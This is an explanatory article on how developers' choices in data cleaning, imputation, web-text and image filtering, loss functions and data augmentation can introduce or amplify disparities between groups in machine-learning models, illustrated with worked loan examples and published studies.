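# How data changes, objectives, algorithms and fine-tuning introduce bias into AI systems

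## What does it mean for a training step to introduce bias?

In most news reports, bias in artificial intelligence (AI) means a system's tendency to treat one group of people worse than another. For example, a lender's model might reject a larger share of reliable borrowers in one ethnic group than in another, or a medical model might miss more heart attacks in women than in men. Most such systems are built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Bias is usually blamed on these examples, which are often biased already, but developers' choices can also introduce it. Developers decide which records to throw out, what quantity the model should predict, how to score its mistakes, how to train it and how much to shrink it afterwards. As a result, two teams that start with identical records can produce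 models that treat groups quite differently.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, object to the phrase "biased data" because it implies that a dataset is a fixed object, separate from the human choices that produced it, and draws attention away from what developers do with the data later.

### Three meanings of one word

In statistics, bias is error that tends in one direction. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy, random variation in its readings averages out over repeated weighings, but the two-kilogram error remains. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) use this sense in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, defining bias as systematic error that a larger sample does not reduce. They accept that a real and well-studied difference between populations is therefore not bias, however unfair it may be, though many readers will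 find this odd.

Machine learning has its own technical sense of "bias". Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly, and most of them are useless on new cases because they only memorise. A learner therefore needs a basis for preferring some functions to others, such as an assumption that the answer is a straight line. Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in a 1980 paper, and the field now calls it inductive bias. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, point out that every learning method needs some of it. A model with too little fits noise, while too much prevents it from fitting anything well. In the analysis in *How to Shift Bias*, a strong inductive bias minimises statistical bias if it is correct, and an equally strong one maximises it if it is wrong.

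Bias can also mean a systematic disadvantage to a group, as when people call a hiring system sexist. This is the sense in which a training step can introduce bias, though usage varies. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) reserve "bias" for differences in a model's predictions and "disparity" for differences in patients' health. More broadly, a disparity can be any measured difference between groups in a model's errors, decisions or descriptions of people. Introduced bias is the part of such a disparity that appears when developers change one training choice and hold everything else fixed.

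Hellström and colleagues also distinguish bias in a step from bias in the resulting model. A biased step does not always produce a biased model, and sometimes it produces a fairer one. For example, a developer who restricts the learner to functions with equal error rates for men and women adds inductive bias to remove social bias.

### The making of a model

Suresh and Guttag describe a bank that wants a model to recommend whether to approve loans. The team starts with records of past applicants' incomes, occupations and debts, and whether each person repaid. To prepare the data, the team might fill gaps in credit histories with estimates, merge detailed medical specialities into "physician", and rescale income to run from 0 to 1. It may also delete records that look unreliable, or add altered copies and newly generated examples (data augmentation). Of 1,000 records, the team might use 600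 for training, 100 for comparing candidate models, and 300 for a final test.

Next the team chooses a target, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. The bank would like to know who is creditworthy, but nobody records creditworthiness, so the team picks a proxy such as repayment of an earlier loan. It also picks a loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors and that training makes as small as possible. A common one adds up squared errors:

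Loss = sum over all applicants of (prediction − outcome)²

If the model predicts 0.9 for someone who defaulted (outcome 0), that person adds 0.81 to the loss. If it predicts 0.6 for someone who repaid (outcome 1), that person adds 0.16. The formula has no term for group membership.

Training searches for weights that make this total small. The developers choose the type of model, how fast the weights change, when to stop, and often a form of regularisation, which limits the model's complexity so that it does not merely memorise the training data. The trained model usually outputs a score, and someone must set the threshold for approval. Hellström and colleagues note that a threshold can itself disadvantage a group with few records, because less data normally means more uncertainty, and the bank may reject an applicant whom the model rates as creditworthy but with too little confidence.

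Many models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, uses broad data such as web text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers of language models call all the stages after pretraining "post-training". *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces the post-training stages in OLMo 3, an openly released family of language models. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and teaches the model to imitate example answers. Preference training then raises the probability of the better answer in each of many ranked pairs, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check. The developers of OLMo 3 also released checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can measure what each stage did.

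Compression is an optional last step. Developers make a model cheaper to run by deleting weights that seem to contribute little (pruning) or storing the weights with fewer digits.

### Suresh and Guttag's map of sources

Harm to a group can enter at many points in this process, and Suresh and Guttag sort the points into seven sources.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world contains the pattern, and accurate data reproduce it | Numerical representations of words, learned from news and web text, tie "nurse" to women |
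| Representation bias | The sample contains too few people of some kind | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India |
| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor proxy, or a poorer one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, though police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | General-purpose tools misread tweets from young people in Chicago gangs, where a line that sounds aggressive may be a local rapper's lyric |
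| Learning bias | A modelling choice widens differences in performance | Pruned models lose more accuracy on examples with rare attributes |
| Evaluation bias | The benchmark does not resemble the people whom the model will serve | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its purpose | Courts use a score for the risk of re-offending to help set the length of a sentence |

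A 2019 draft of the framework had six categories. The later version added learning bias, which covers cases where the data stay the same and a choice about the objective or the size of the model causes the harm. In the pruning example, the smaller model has limited capacity, so it keeps the information about frequent features and loses the rest. The categories overlap, and the framework has no separate stage for fine-tuning, which brings new data, a new target and more training at once.

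The map helps in choosing a remedy. The 2019 draft of *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) opens with an invented example of two colleagues. An engineer is building a smile detector and finds that it misses more smiles in women than in men. She collects many more images of women, until women and men are equally represented, and the detector improves on women. Her co-worker wants to predict job candidates' suitability using a dataset of ratings by human assessors. His model is much less likely to rate women as suitable. He follows her example and gathers many more samples of women, but the result does not change.

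More data on women helped the smile detector because it had too little. The hiring model's problem was its target. The ratings it learned to predict were a proxy for actual qualification and were lower for women, and every new record added another rating of the same kind. Suresh and Guttag (2021) describe model-making as a chain of functions, in which *s* draws a sample from the population and *t* turns the thing one cares about into the recorded label. Collecting more data on women changes *s*, but the hiring model's fault lies in *t*, so changing *s* alone cannot fix it. The same reasoning applies to the health systems that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.

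### Measuring a disparity

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group to whom the model gives the positive decision. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the fairness-auditing library Fairlearn, defines the disparity between groups as the highest group's rate minus the lowest's. Selection rates don't measure whether the people selected were qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another at the same rate. They add that this can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on one group.

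Their alternative looks only at people who should get the positive decision. The true positive rate is the share of those people who do get it: among applicants who would repay, the fraction whom the bank approves. Equal opportunity holds when this rate is the same for every group, and the equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' rates:

Gap = P(approved | would repay, group A) − P(approved | would repay, group B)

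The measure doesn't cover people who would default, so a model can satisfy it and still approve far more future defaulters from one group than from another. The measure also depends on the recorded outcomes. Hellström and colleagues warn that if those outcomes are biased human decisions, equal error rates show only that the model is no more biased than the people who made them. The hiring model could get a perfect score of zero if the auditor treated the assessors' ratings as the truth about who was suitable.

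Calibration by group means that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in every group, and that this rate matches the score. If a model gives 0.8 to some applicants in group A and some in group B, about eight in ten should repay in each set. A calibrated model can still have a large equal opportunity gap. Its average score for a group matches the group's base rate, the share who would repay. A group with a lower base rate therefore gets lower scores on average, and a smaller share of its reliable borrowers may clear the same threshold.

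When there are many groups, researchers often report worst-group accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as the lowest accuracy among the groups when each is measured separately. Average accuracy can be much higher. In one experiment in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), the groups combined race and income, and the test data differed from the training data. A conventionally trained model had an average accuracy of 0.55 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.08.

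Language models generate text and don't necessarily approve or reject anyone, so researchers use other measures of bias, commonly stereotype preference. The benchmark CrowS-Pairs contains sentence pairs such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence. A score of 50 means no systematic preference in either direction.

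Published scores on this benchmark are hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) describes the original method as scoring the words that the two sentences in a pair share. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) scores the words that differ, and *MASCRDM* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of every word in the sentence. The sentence pairs are also weak. *In-Depth Look* cites a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues that found only 3% of them admissible. The change in score between two versions of one model is easier to defend than either score alone if both use the same scoring rule, but flaws in the sentence pairs still affect it.

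### Changing one step

Developers can test whether a step introduces bias by building the model with and without a change to that step and comparing the disparities between groups. Suppose a bank tests its loan model on 250 applicants who would repay, 200 from group A and 50 from group B. It then changes only one step, such as the rule for deleting incomplete records, and trains the model again.

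| | Would repay | Approved before the change | Approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 180 (rate 0.9) | 180 (rate 0.9) |
| Group B | 50 | 35 (rate 0.7) | 30 (rate 0.6) |
| Equal opportunity gap | | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The altered step introduced 0.1 of the final 0.3 gap. The other 0.2 was already there, and this comparison cannot explain it. The overall true positive rate falls only slightly, from 215 in 250 (86%) to 210 in 250 (84%), while group B loses one in seven of its approvals.

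Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, applied this procedure to 69 data preparation stages in 37 published pipelines (ordered series of steps that end in a model). For each stage, they trained the pipeline with and without that stage on the same 70% of the data and compared the two sets of predictions for the remaining 30%. One of their scores covers only qualified people. A person counts +1 if the stage turns a rejection into an approval, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They add up the counts in each group, divide by the number of qualified people in it, and subtract one group's result from the other's. In the bank's case, that gives 0/200 for group A and −5/50 for group B, a difference of 0.1, which equals the change in the equal opportunity gap.

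Training involves chance, so Biswas and Rajan ran every comparison ten times and reported the mean and the spread. The bank would need to do the same, because five people account for its whole result.

Some steps cannot be removed. A program needs some way to turn categories such as occupation into numbers, and a learner needs a loss function. Biswas and Rajan replaced the category encoders with a reference method that had shown no bias in their trials. The bias a step introduces is therefore always relative to an alternative, and a different alternative can give a different figure.

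Steps can also offset each other's bias. One of Biswas and Rajan's pipelines predicts credit risk from a German dataset of 1,000 people, after one transformation condenses the features and another selects the most informative ones. The selection rates of women and men differ by only 0.5 percentage points with both transformations, but women's rate is 11.7 points lower when both are removed. Removing feature selection alone showed that it had been changing the prediction from good credit to bad for 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men, so it favoured women and offset a disparity from elsewhere. That 2.5-point effect is much smaller than the 12-point change from removing both, and the test set had only about 300 people, so the figures do not establish how much each transformation contributed.

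A gap between groups can also disappear because the model has become less accurate. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examines a system that flags harmful videos from their images, speech and on-screen text. Removing the images eliminated the gap, but only because the system then flagged every video, and accuracy fell from 94.94% to 74.68%. A comparison of gaps therefore needs to include accuracy.

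No theory yet lets developers skip the retraining. *Position* (2026) describes fairness research as still largely diagnostic, meaning that researchers can measure bias after training but cannot work out in advance which change to the data would produce a desired model. For large language models, a second full training run is expensive. Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages is cheaper, but the results need careful interpretation. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, one OLMo model's preference for harmless options, which is not a disparity between groups of people, jumped at preference training. A sibling model trained through the same stages with different preference data showed no jump, so the change could not be attributed to preference training in general.

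### Passing on, amplifying and introducing

A model can show a disparity that no training step introduced. Suppose the bank approved 60% of group A and 50% of group B in its past records. A model that learns from those decisions and approves the groups at the same rates has passed the disparity on. Models can also pass disparities to other models, which Hellström and colleagues call inherited bias. In their example, a smile detector works less well for some ages, and its output becomes training data for another system.

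If the bank's model approves 65% of one group and 45% of the other, it has amplified the disparity from ten points to twenty. Amplification means that a model shows a stronger link between group and outcome than its training data contain. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a related comparison between the disparity in the real world and the disparity in a generative model's output. It splits the change into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect through things that membership influences, and a spurious effect from other associations.

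All of these comparisons are between a model and its data or the world. Measuring introduced bias means comparing one model with another, which can give a different answer. Suppose the bank's first training procedure produced a gap of four points and a new loss function raises it to ten. The new loss function has introduced six points of disparity, but the finished model does not amplify the gap in its data, which is also ten points.

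Researchers do not always distinguish introducing bias from amplifying it. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports "bias amplification" in models that outline anatomy in medical images. The gap between age groups was 0.0661 for a model trained on labels known to be biased and 0.0399 for the baseline model, an increase of 66%. If the two models differed only in their labels, this comparison measures bias that the labels introduced. To show amplification, the researchers would have to compare the first model's gap with the gap in the biased labels.

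## How do cleaning and filtering the data change which groups a model serves?

Developers usually start preparing a dataset by cleaning and filtering it. Their rules rarely mention groups and instead target features such as blank fields or swear words. If those features are more common in one group's records, the same rule alters that group's data more.

### Missing values in tables

Data is often missing more for some groups than for others. *Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2021) describes a survey of American high school students in which the parents' answers had 6–7% more missing values for Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students than for White and Asian students. The difference was 15% on questions about a second caregiver, because more students in the first four groups live with a single parent.

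*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) traces missing medical test results to three causes. Some patients cannot reach or afford the test. Guidelines may recommend it only for the kinds of people studied in earlier research, as with heart disease, where researchers concentrated on men. A doctor who doesn't expect a disease in some group may not look for it.

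The simplest way to handle missing data is to delete every incomplete record. Suppose a bank has records of 800 past borrowers in group A and 200 in group B, and incomes are missing for 5% of A and 40% of B. Deletion leaves 760 and 120 records, so B's share of the training data falls from 20% to under 14%. The model has less evidence about B, and its errors on B make up a smaller part of the training loss. Deletion also doesn't help once the model is in use, because the bank still has to make decisions about applicants with no recorded income.

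Many developers therefore fill the gaps (imputation), often with the overall average. Suppose incomes average $40,000 in both groups, the gaps occur at random within each group, and the bank enters $40,000 in every gap. Forty people in A and eighty in B now have the same income on file, whatever they earn. The income column still captures 95% of the variation in A's true incomes, but only 60% of B's.

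Now suppose new applicants' data have gaps at the same rates, and the bank approves anyone whose listed income is above $45,000. For simplicity, assume that the applicants who would repay are exactly those who truly earn more than $45,000, 200 in A and 50 in B. The bank approves 190 of the 200 (95%) and 30 of the 50 (60%), so the equal opportunity gap is 0.35. With complete data, it would have been zero.

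If everyone earning over $35,000 would repay and the bank uses that lower cut-off, all the applicants with missing incomes get loans. The bank then rejects no reliable borrowers, but it lends to 40% of the unreliable applicants in B and only 5% of those in A. A real model would have other features to go on, which would soften both effects.

The fill can also be wrong on average. If A's incomes average $50,000 and B's $40,000, the average of the recorded incomes is about $48,600, because most of them belong to A. The filled values are then $1,400 too low for A on average and $8,600 too high for B. Jeong and colleagues derive how far the squared error of a filled value can differ between two groups when the gaps are random within each:

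Difference in error = |(p_B − p_A) × (m_B − m_A)² + (v_A − v_B)|

Here *p* is a group's share of all the missing values, *m* is the group's average and *v* is its variance, a measure of spread. The formula assumes that the developer fills in the best possible single number, the average of the missing incomes. In the bank's case that is about $43,300, since two-thirds of the missing incomes are group B's, and group A would get the larger errors. But nobody knows that average, so the bank has to use the average of the recorded incomes, which shifts the larger errors to group B.

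Jeong and colleagues suggest filling each group's missing values with that group's own average when the groups have very different averages and doing so is legal and ethical. Jeanselme and colleagues show that this can backfire. For example, if doctors run a blood test on nearly everyone in group A, but in group B only on patients who already look very ill, B's recorded average describes its sickest members. Using that average to fill the gaps makes B's healthier members look ill too. The overall average, which comes mostly from A, could be closer to the true values for B's untested patients.

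If B's gaps were random, B's own average would be the better choice. We can't tell from the recorded data which situation applies, and Jeanselme and colleagues prove that the choice between the two methods depends on why the values are missing. In simulations and in MIMIC III, a widely used set of hospital records, they found that methods that perform similarly overall can leave different performance gaps between groups. In some cases, switching methods reversed which group the model served better. According to a review they cite, 65% of machine learning papers on clinical applications mention missing data, but only 24% analyse how their handling of it affects the conclusions.

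### Experiments with automated cleaning

Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of several kinds of cleaning together in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*. They trained 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease, with and without various repairs to the data. Each comparison used 100 models per version. They measured the equal opportunity gap and predictive parity, which compares the share of approved people in each group who deserved approval. A bank might care more about predictive parity because it reflects how many of its loans go bad.

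The table gives their results for groups defined by sex, race or age alone. The comparisons it leaves out showed no statistically significant change.

| Repair | Comparisons | Equal opportunity worsened | Equal opportunity improved | Predictive parity worsened | Predictive parity improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling missing values | 108 | 40 (37%) | 16 (15%) | 24 (22%) | 33 (31%) |
| Replacing outliers | 189 | 92 (49%) | 7 (4%) | 45 (24%) | 28 (15%) |
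| Flipping suspected wrong labels | 21 | 1 (5%) | 17 (81%) | 10 (48%) | 7 (33%) |

The comparisons all use the same five datasets, so the percentages do not estimate how likely a new project is to see the same effect. Most models cannot train on blank fields, so Guha and colleagues deleted the incomplete training records to make the "uncleaned" version for missing values. The first row therefore compares filling in blanks with deleting records, and the 37% does not mean that filling was worse than having complete data.

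Outlier removal starts by flagging values far from the rest. One standard rule takes the range that contains the middle half of the values and flags anything more than 1.5 times that range's width beyond either end. If most people in the data belong to group A, a value that is ordinary for group B could be flagged. Guha and colleagues did not find that the rules consistently flagged disadvantaged groups more often, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain their whole result. The 1.5-times rule made fairness worse in 50% of cases, compared with 25% for a rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the average. Replacing outliers also reduced accuracy in 48% of the comparisons, so there is little reason to do it automatically.

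To find wrong labels, Guha and colleagues used a program that trains a model and flags records whose labels conflict with the model's predictions. They then flipped those labels in the training data. In only 21 comparisons, this improved accuracy 62% of the time and nearly always improved equal opportunity, but it worsened predictive parity more often than it improved it. Nobody has verified the labels in these datasets either, so some of the flipped labels may have been correct records of unusual people.

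The results also depended on how Guha and colleagues defined the groups. When they compared people with two disadvantages, such as Black women, with people who had neither, such as white men, filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 28 of 54 comparisons and worsened it in 3. Equal opportunity improved in 15 and worsened in 12.

A developer who tries several repairs can usually find one that does not worsen fairness. Guha and colleagues found at least one such repair in 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness measure. For missing categories, such as occupation, the most helpful repair was to fill the field with a constant that marks it as missing. The model can then use the missing value as information. In one census dataset, for instance, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them.

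Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), in *Still More Shades of Null*, deleted values from complete datasets so they could compare models trained on the repaired data with models trained on the complete data. They tested 15 ways of handling missing values on seven datasets, in 29,736 pipelines. When the pattern of missing values was the same in training and testing, most methods left the difference in true positive rates between groups about where it had been with complete data, whether that was near zero or about 0.2.

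That changed when values were missing from the test data for a different reason, or at a different rate, than in the training data. A bank could cause such a shift just by redesigning its application form. Under these shifts, the disparity on a diabetes dataset rose or fell with no consistent trend across methods. Neither the accuracy of the filled values nor how even that accuracy was across groups reliably predicted how fair the final model would be.

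Khan and colleagues found that deleting incomplete records was the worst method overall, especially on small datasets. But it narrowed the gap on a bank's marketing data, in a simulation where disadvantaged people withheld information that would have hurt their chances. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) had reported that incomplete records seemed fairer than the rest. Khan and colleagues object that fairness is a property of a model's decisions, not of records, and read the result as evidence that deleting incomplete records can make a model less fair.

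Developers sometimes delete complete records too. If 90% of loans were repaid, they may discard repaid loans at random until the two outcomes are equally common. The discarded records come mostly from whichever group has more repaid loans, so the mix of groups changes. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) warns that this can have undesired effects on fairness. Developers can instead add generated records of the rarer outcome, but this causes other problems.

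### Blocklists for web text

Filtering removes far more from a language model's training data than from a bank's tables. The developers of C4, a collection of English web pages used to train Google's T5 models, started with an April 2019 snapshot of the web. They dropped lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, then pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also removed every page containing a word from a "bad words" list, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities.

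Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without the word list and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 21% of the text. Long pages were probably removed more often because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

Only 31% of the removed pages were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. They read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

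They also estimated each page's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Estimated dialect | Share of pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Some of this difference may come from the measurement. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and the dialect model may be more likely to classify a page as African American English because it contains that word. The model was also trained on tweets, which differ from most web pages.

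The list removed a real share of the pages in African American English, but most of the imbalance in C4 was already present in what the earlier filters had let through. Pages in this dialect make up 0.07% of the final collection. If the list removed 42% of such pages, they were only about 0.11% of the collection before it ran.

### Classifiers that select "quality" text

A word list cannot tell a good article from spam, so many developers train a classifier to do it. The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is the best-known example, and it worked roughly like this:

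1. OpenAI chose sources that it considered good, including Wikipedia, books and pages to which Reddit users had linked.
2. It trained a classifier to distinguish text in these sources from ordinary web text.
3. The classifier scored every page in a large crawl of the web.
4. OpenAI kept high-scoring pages, along with a few low-scoring ones chosen at random.

Applying this filter and removing duplicates cut the crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, just over 1% of its original size.

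The classifier predicts how closely a text resembles the chosen sources, which is a proxy for quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of the filter on articles from American high school newspapers. All were student journalism, but articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The scores also did not match other plausible measures of quality, such as factual accuracy and literary prizes. The study concludes that the filter favours the writing of "a narrow, powerful sector of society".

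*AboutMe* (2024) examined more broadly whose pages get filtered out. It collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from websites, covering people's interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten common filters on their pages. Some of the quality classifiers behaved like topic filters, regardless of how well the pages were written. Language detectors also missed English pages from some parts of the world. This matters for C4 too, because its 99% threshold can easily exclude varieties of English that a detector identifies with less confidence.

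### Does filtering make language models better?

Filtering training data can improve a model's performance. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2020), which introduced the C4 dataset, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text. The model trained on unfiltered text did worse on every group of tasks. But too much filtering can also hurt performance. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* cites a 2021 experiment in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter did so.

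A model's average performance can hide worse performance for particular groups. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would do poorly on text by and about minorities, but did not train a model to check. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran a closely related experiment in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a classifier for toxic text instead of a word list. Their detoxified models produced less toxic text but became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects.

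A filter is most likely to help a group if it removes abuse aimed at the group and keeps what its members write. Word lists often miss hateful text that contains no listed word and remove harmless text that contains one. Choosing sources may work better. In C4, Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned particular ethnicities. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a difference of 7.5 points. The difference was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A model trained on C4 showed the same preference when it had to choose, for example, whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. Selecting text with smaller differences might reduce such preferences, but Dodge and colleagues did not retrain the model to test this.

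A filter's effect on stereotypes also depends on the text it filters. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the same quality classifier raised a model's CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on another.

### Filtering images for DALL-E 2

*DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (OpenAI, 2022) gives an unusually complete account of a filter's side effects. OpenAI wanted to keep DALL·E 2, its system for generating images from written descriptions, from producing sexual or violent pictures, so it trained classifiers to find such images and removed them from the training data. It preferred to lose some harmless images rather than keep harmful ones, reasoning that a model can learn new things later but has trouble forgetting.

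The filtered model generated fewer women. Given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, or that the classifiers may have labelled images of women as sexual too often.

To check this on the whole dataset, OpenAI counted words in the images' captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5%. The pictures of chief executives seem to have changed much more, but they were a few examples the developers had noticed. OpenAI did not report how much the proportion of women changed across prompts in general.

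The company could have put the deleted images back, but that would have defeated the purpose of the filter. It changed how much each remaining image counted in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and turned the guess into a weight:

Weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the model's errors on it count four times as much in the loss. Such images resemble the ones the filter tended to remove. For example, a harmless photograph of a woman on a beach might get a high weight and make up for others that the filter had deleted. OpenAI used a weak classifier because a very accurate one would have learned the filter's rule instead of recognising the broad kinds of images that had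 become scarce.

When OpenAI recounted caption words using these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" had shrunk to about 1% each. Further training with the weights also brought the model's pictures much closer to those of the unfiltered model. Measured by caption words, the weights removed most of the bias that the filter had introduced. They did not correct the bias in the original data, so the model would probably still show more men than women as chief executives.

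Many newer datasets use a different kind of filter, based on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. CLIP scores how well each image fits its caption, and developers discard the low-scoring pairs. *Who's in and Who's Out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) audited this method on CommonPool, a large public collection of image-caption pairs. The filter excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and some of the groups it cut most were already scarce in the unfiltered collection. These rates are estimates, because the researchers inferred group membership from the images and text. The audit also found that CommonPool's separate filter for sexual content had left explicit images in.

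## Why can data augmentation help most classes and harm others?

Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data. For example, a program that trains an image classifier might flip a photograph of a dog from left to right, cut out part of it or change its colours, and keep the label "dog" each time. The program usually makes new random changes whenever the photograph comes up in training, so the model rarely trains on the same picture twice.

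The altered copies teach the model that certain changes don't affect the answer. They also make it harder for the model to memorise individual photographs, so augmentation is a form of regularisation and usually raises average accuracy on new images. But a change that is harmless for one class (a category the model can choose) may not be for another. For example, mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but mirroring a handwritten "b" makes it look like a "d". A change is label-preserving if the original label is still correct afterwards. Developers usually apply the same changes to every class, whether or not they preserve its labels.

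The most widely used strong augmentation for images is the random resized crop. The program cuts out a rectangle covering a random share of the photograph's area, from a minimum that is usually 8% up to 100%, and resizes it to the standard dimensions.

### When the label no longer fits

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, prove that changes that don't preserve the label can make a model wrong. Let *f\** be the true labelling, *f* the trained model, *x* a training example and *y* its label. *T(x)* is the example after a random change, and *E* is the average over the possible changes. Their theorem, with both sums running over all training examples, is:

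If Σ E‖y − f\*(T(x))‖² > 0 and Σ E‖y − f(T(x))‖² = 0, then f differs from f\*

Under the first condition, altering some examples makes their original labels wrong. Under the second, the model has learned to predict those labels anyway, so it misclassifies the altered examples, and more training on the same kind of data won't correct the errors.

The theorem assumes that the model fits every altered copy perfectly, and it doesn't establish which classes will be harmed. Augmentation does harm when altered examples of one class look like real examples of another. But learning to label a patch of blue sky "kite" won't reduce a model's accuracy in practice if it is never shown a picture of plain sky.

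Balestriero and colleagues tested how much images of different classes can be cropped before their labels no longer apply, by giving crops of various sizes to six kinds of trained image classifier. On average, accuracy began to fall when less than about 30% of the picture remained. Some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%. The six classifiers largely agreed on which classes were fragile. A dataset with equal numbers of photographs per class can therefore have very unequal numbers of usable examples after cropping.

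*A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) found the same pattern in smaller datasets. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the program trimmed 36% from the height and width of every training picture. Accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% at a 10% trim and was near zero at 43%. This test is harsher than usual practice because every training picture was trimmed by the same amount, so the model was tested on whole coats after training only on trimmed ones.

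Adding left-right flips made the declines start slightly earlier. The declines started later in a Swin transformer, which processes an image in small patches, than in a ResNet-50, an older and very common type of classifier. The Swin transformer's accuracy on coats began to fall rapidly at a 30% trim, compared with 23% for the ResNet-50, but its best overall accuracy was slightly lower.

### Cropping and weight decay on ImageNet

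In their main experiment, Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They varied the minimum share of the image that a crop could keep from 100% (no cropping) to 8%, and averaged the results of 20 models per setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

These were among the worst results across 1,000 classes. ImageNet's usual test set has only 50 photographs per class, so each drop amounts to about 11 photographs. Averaging 20 models removes much of the random variation from training, but not from the choice of test photographs.

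A developer who picks the setting with the best average accuracy would not notice these losses. Average accuracy was 77.14% with the usual 8% limit and 77.29% with a 10% limit. If each class could have its own best setting, the average would be 79.37%, although some of that gain is due to chance, because it comes from choosing the best of many results for every class.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether they could reject the hypothesis that regularisation had improved accuracy for each class. They included weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. The table gives the share of classes for which they could reject the hypothesis.

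| Model | Regularisation | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random cropping | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| ViT-small | Random cropping | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Random cropping | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Weight decay | 30.3% | 15.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Weight decay | 17.1% | 3.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Weight decay | 78.8% | 63.9% |

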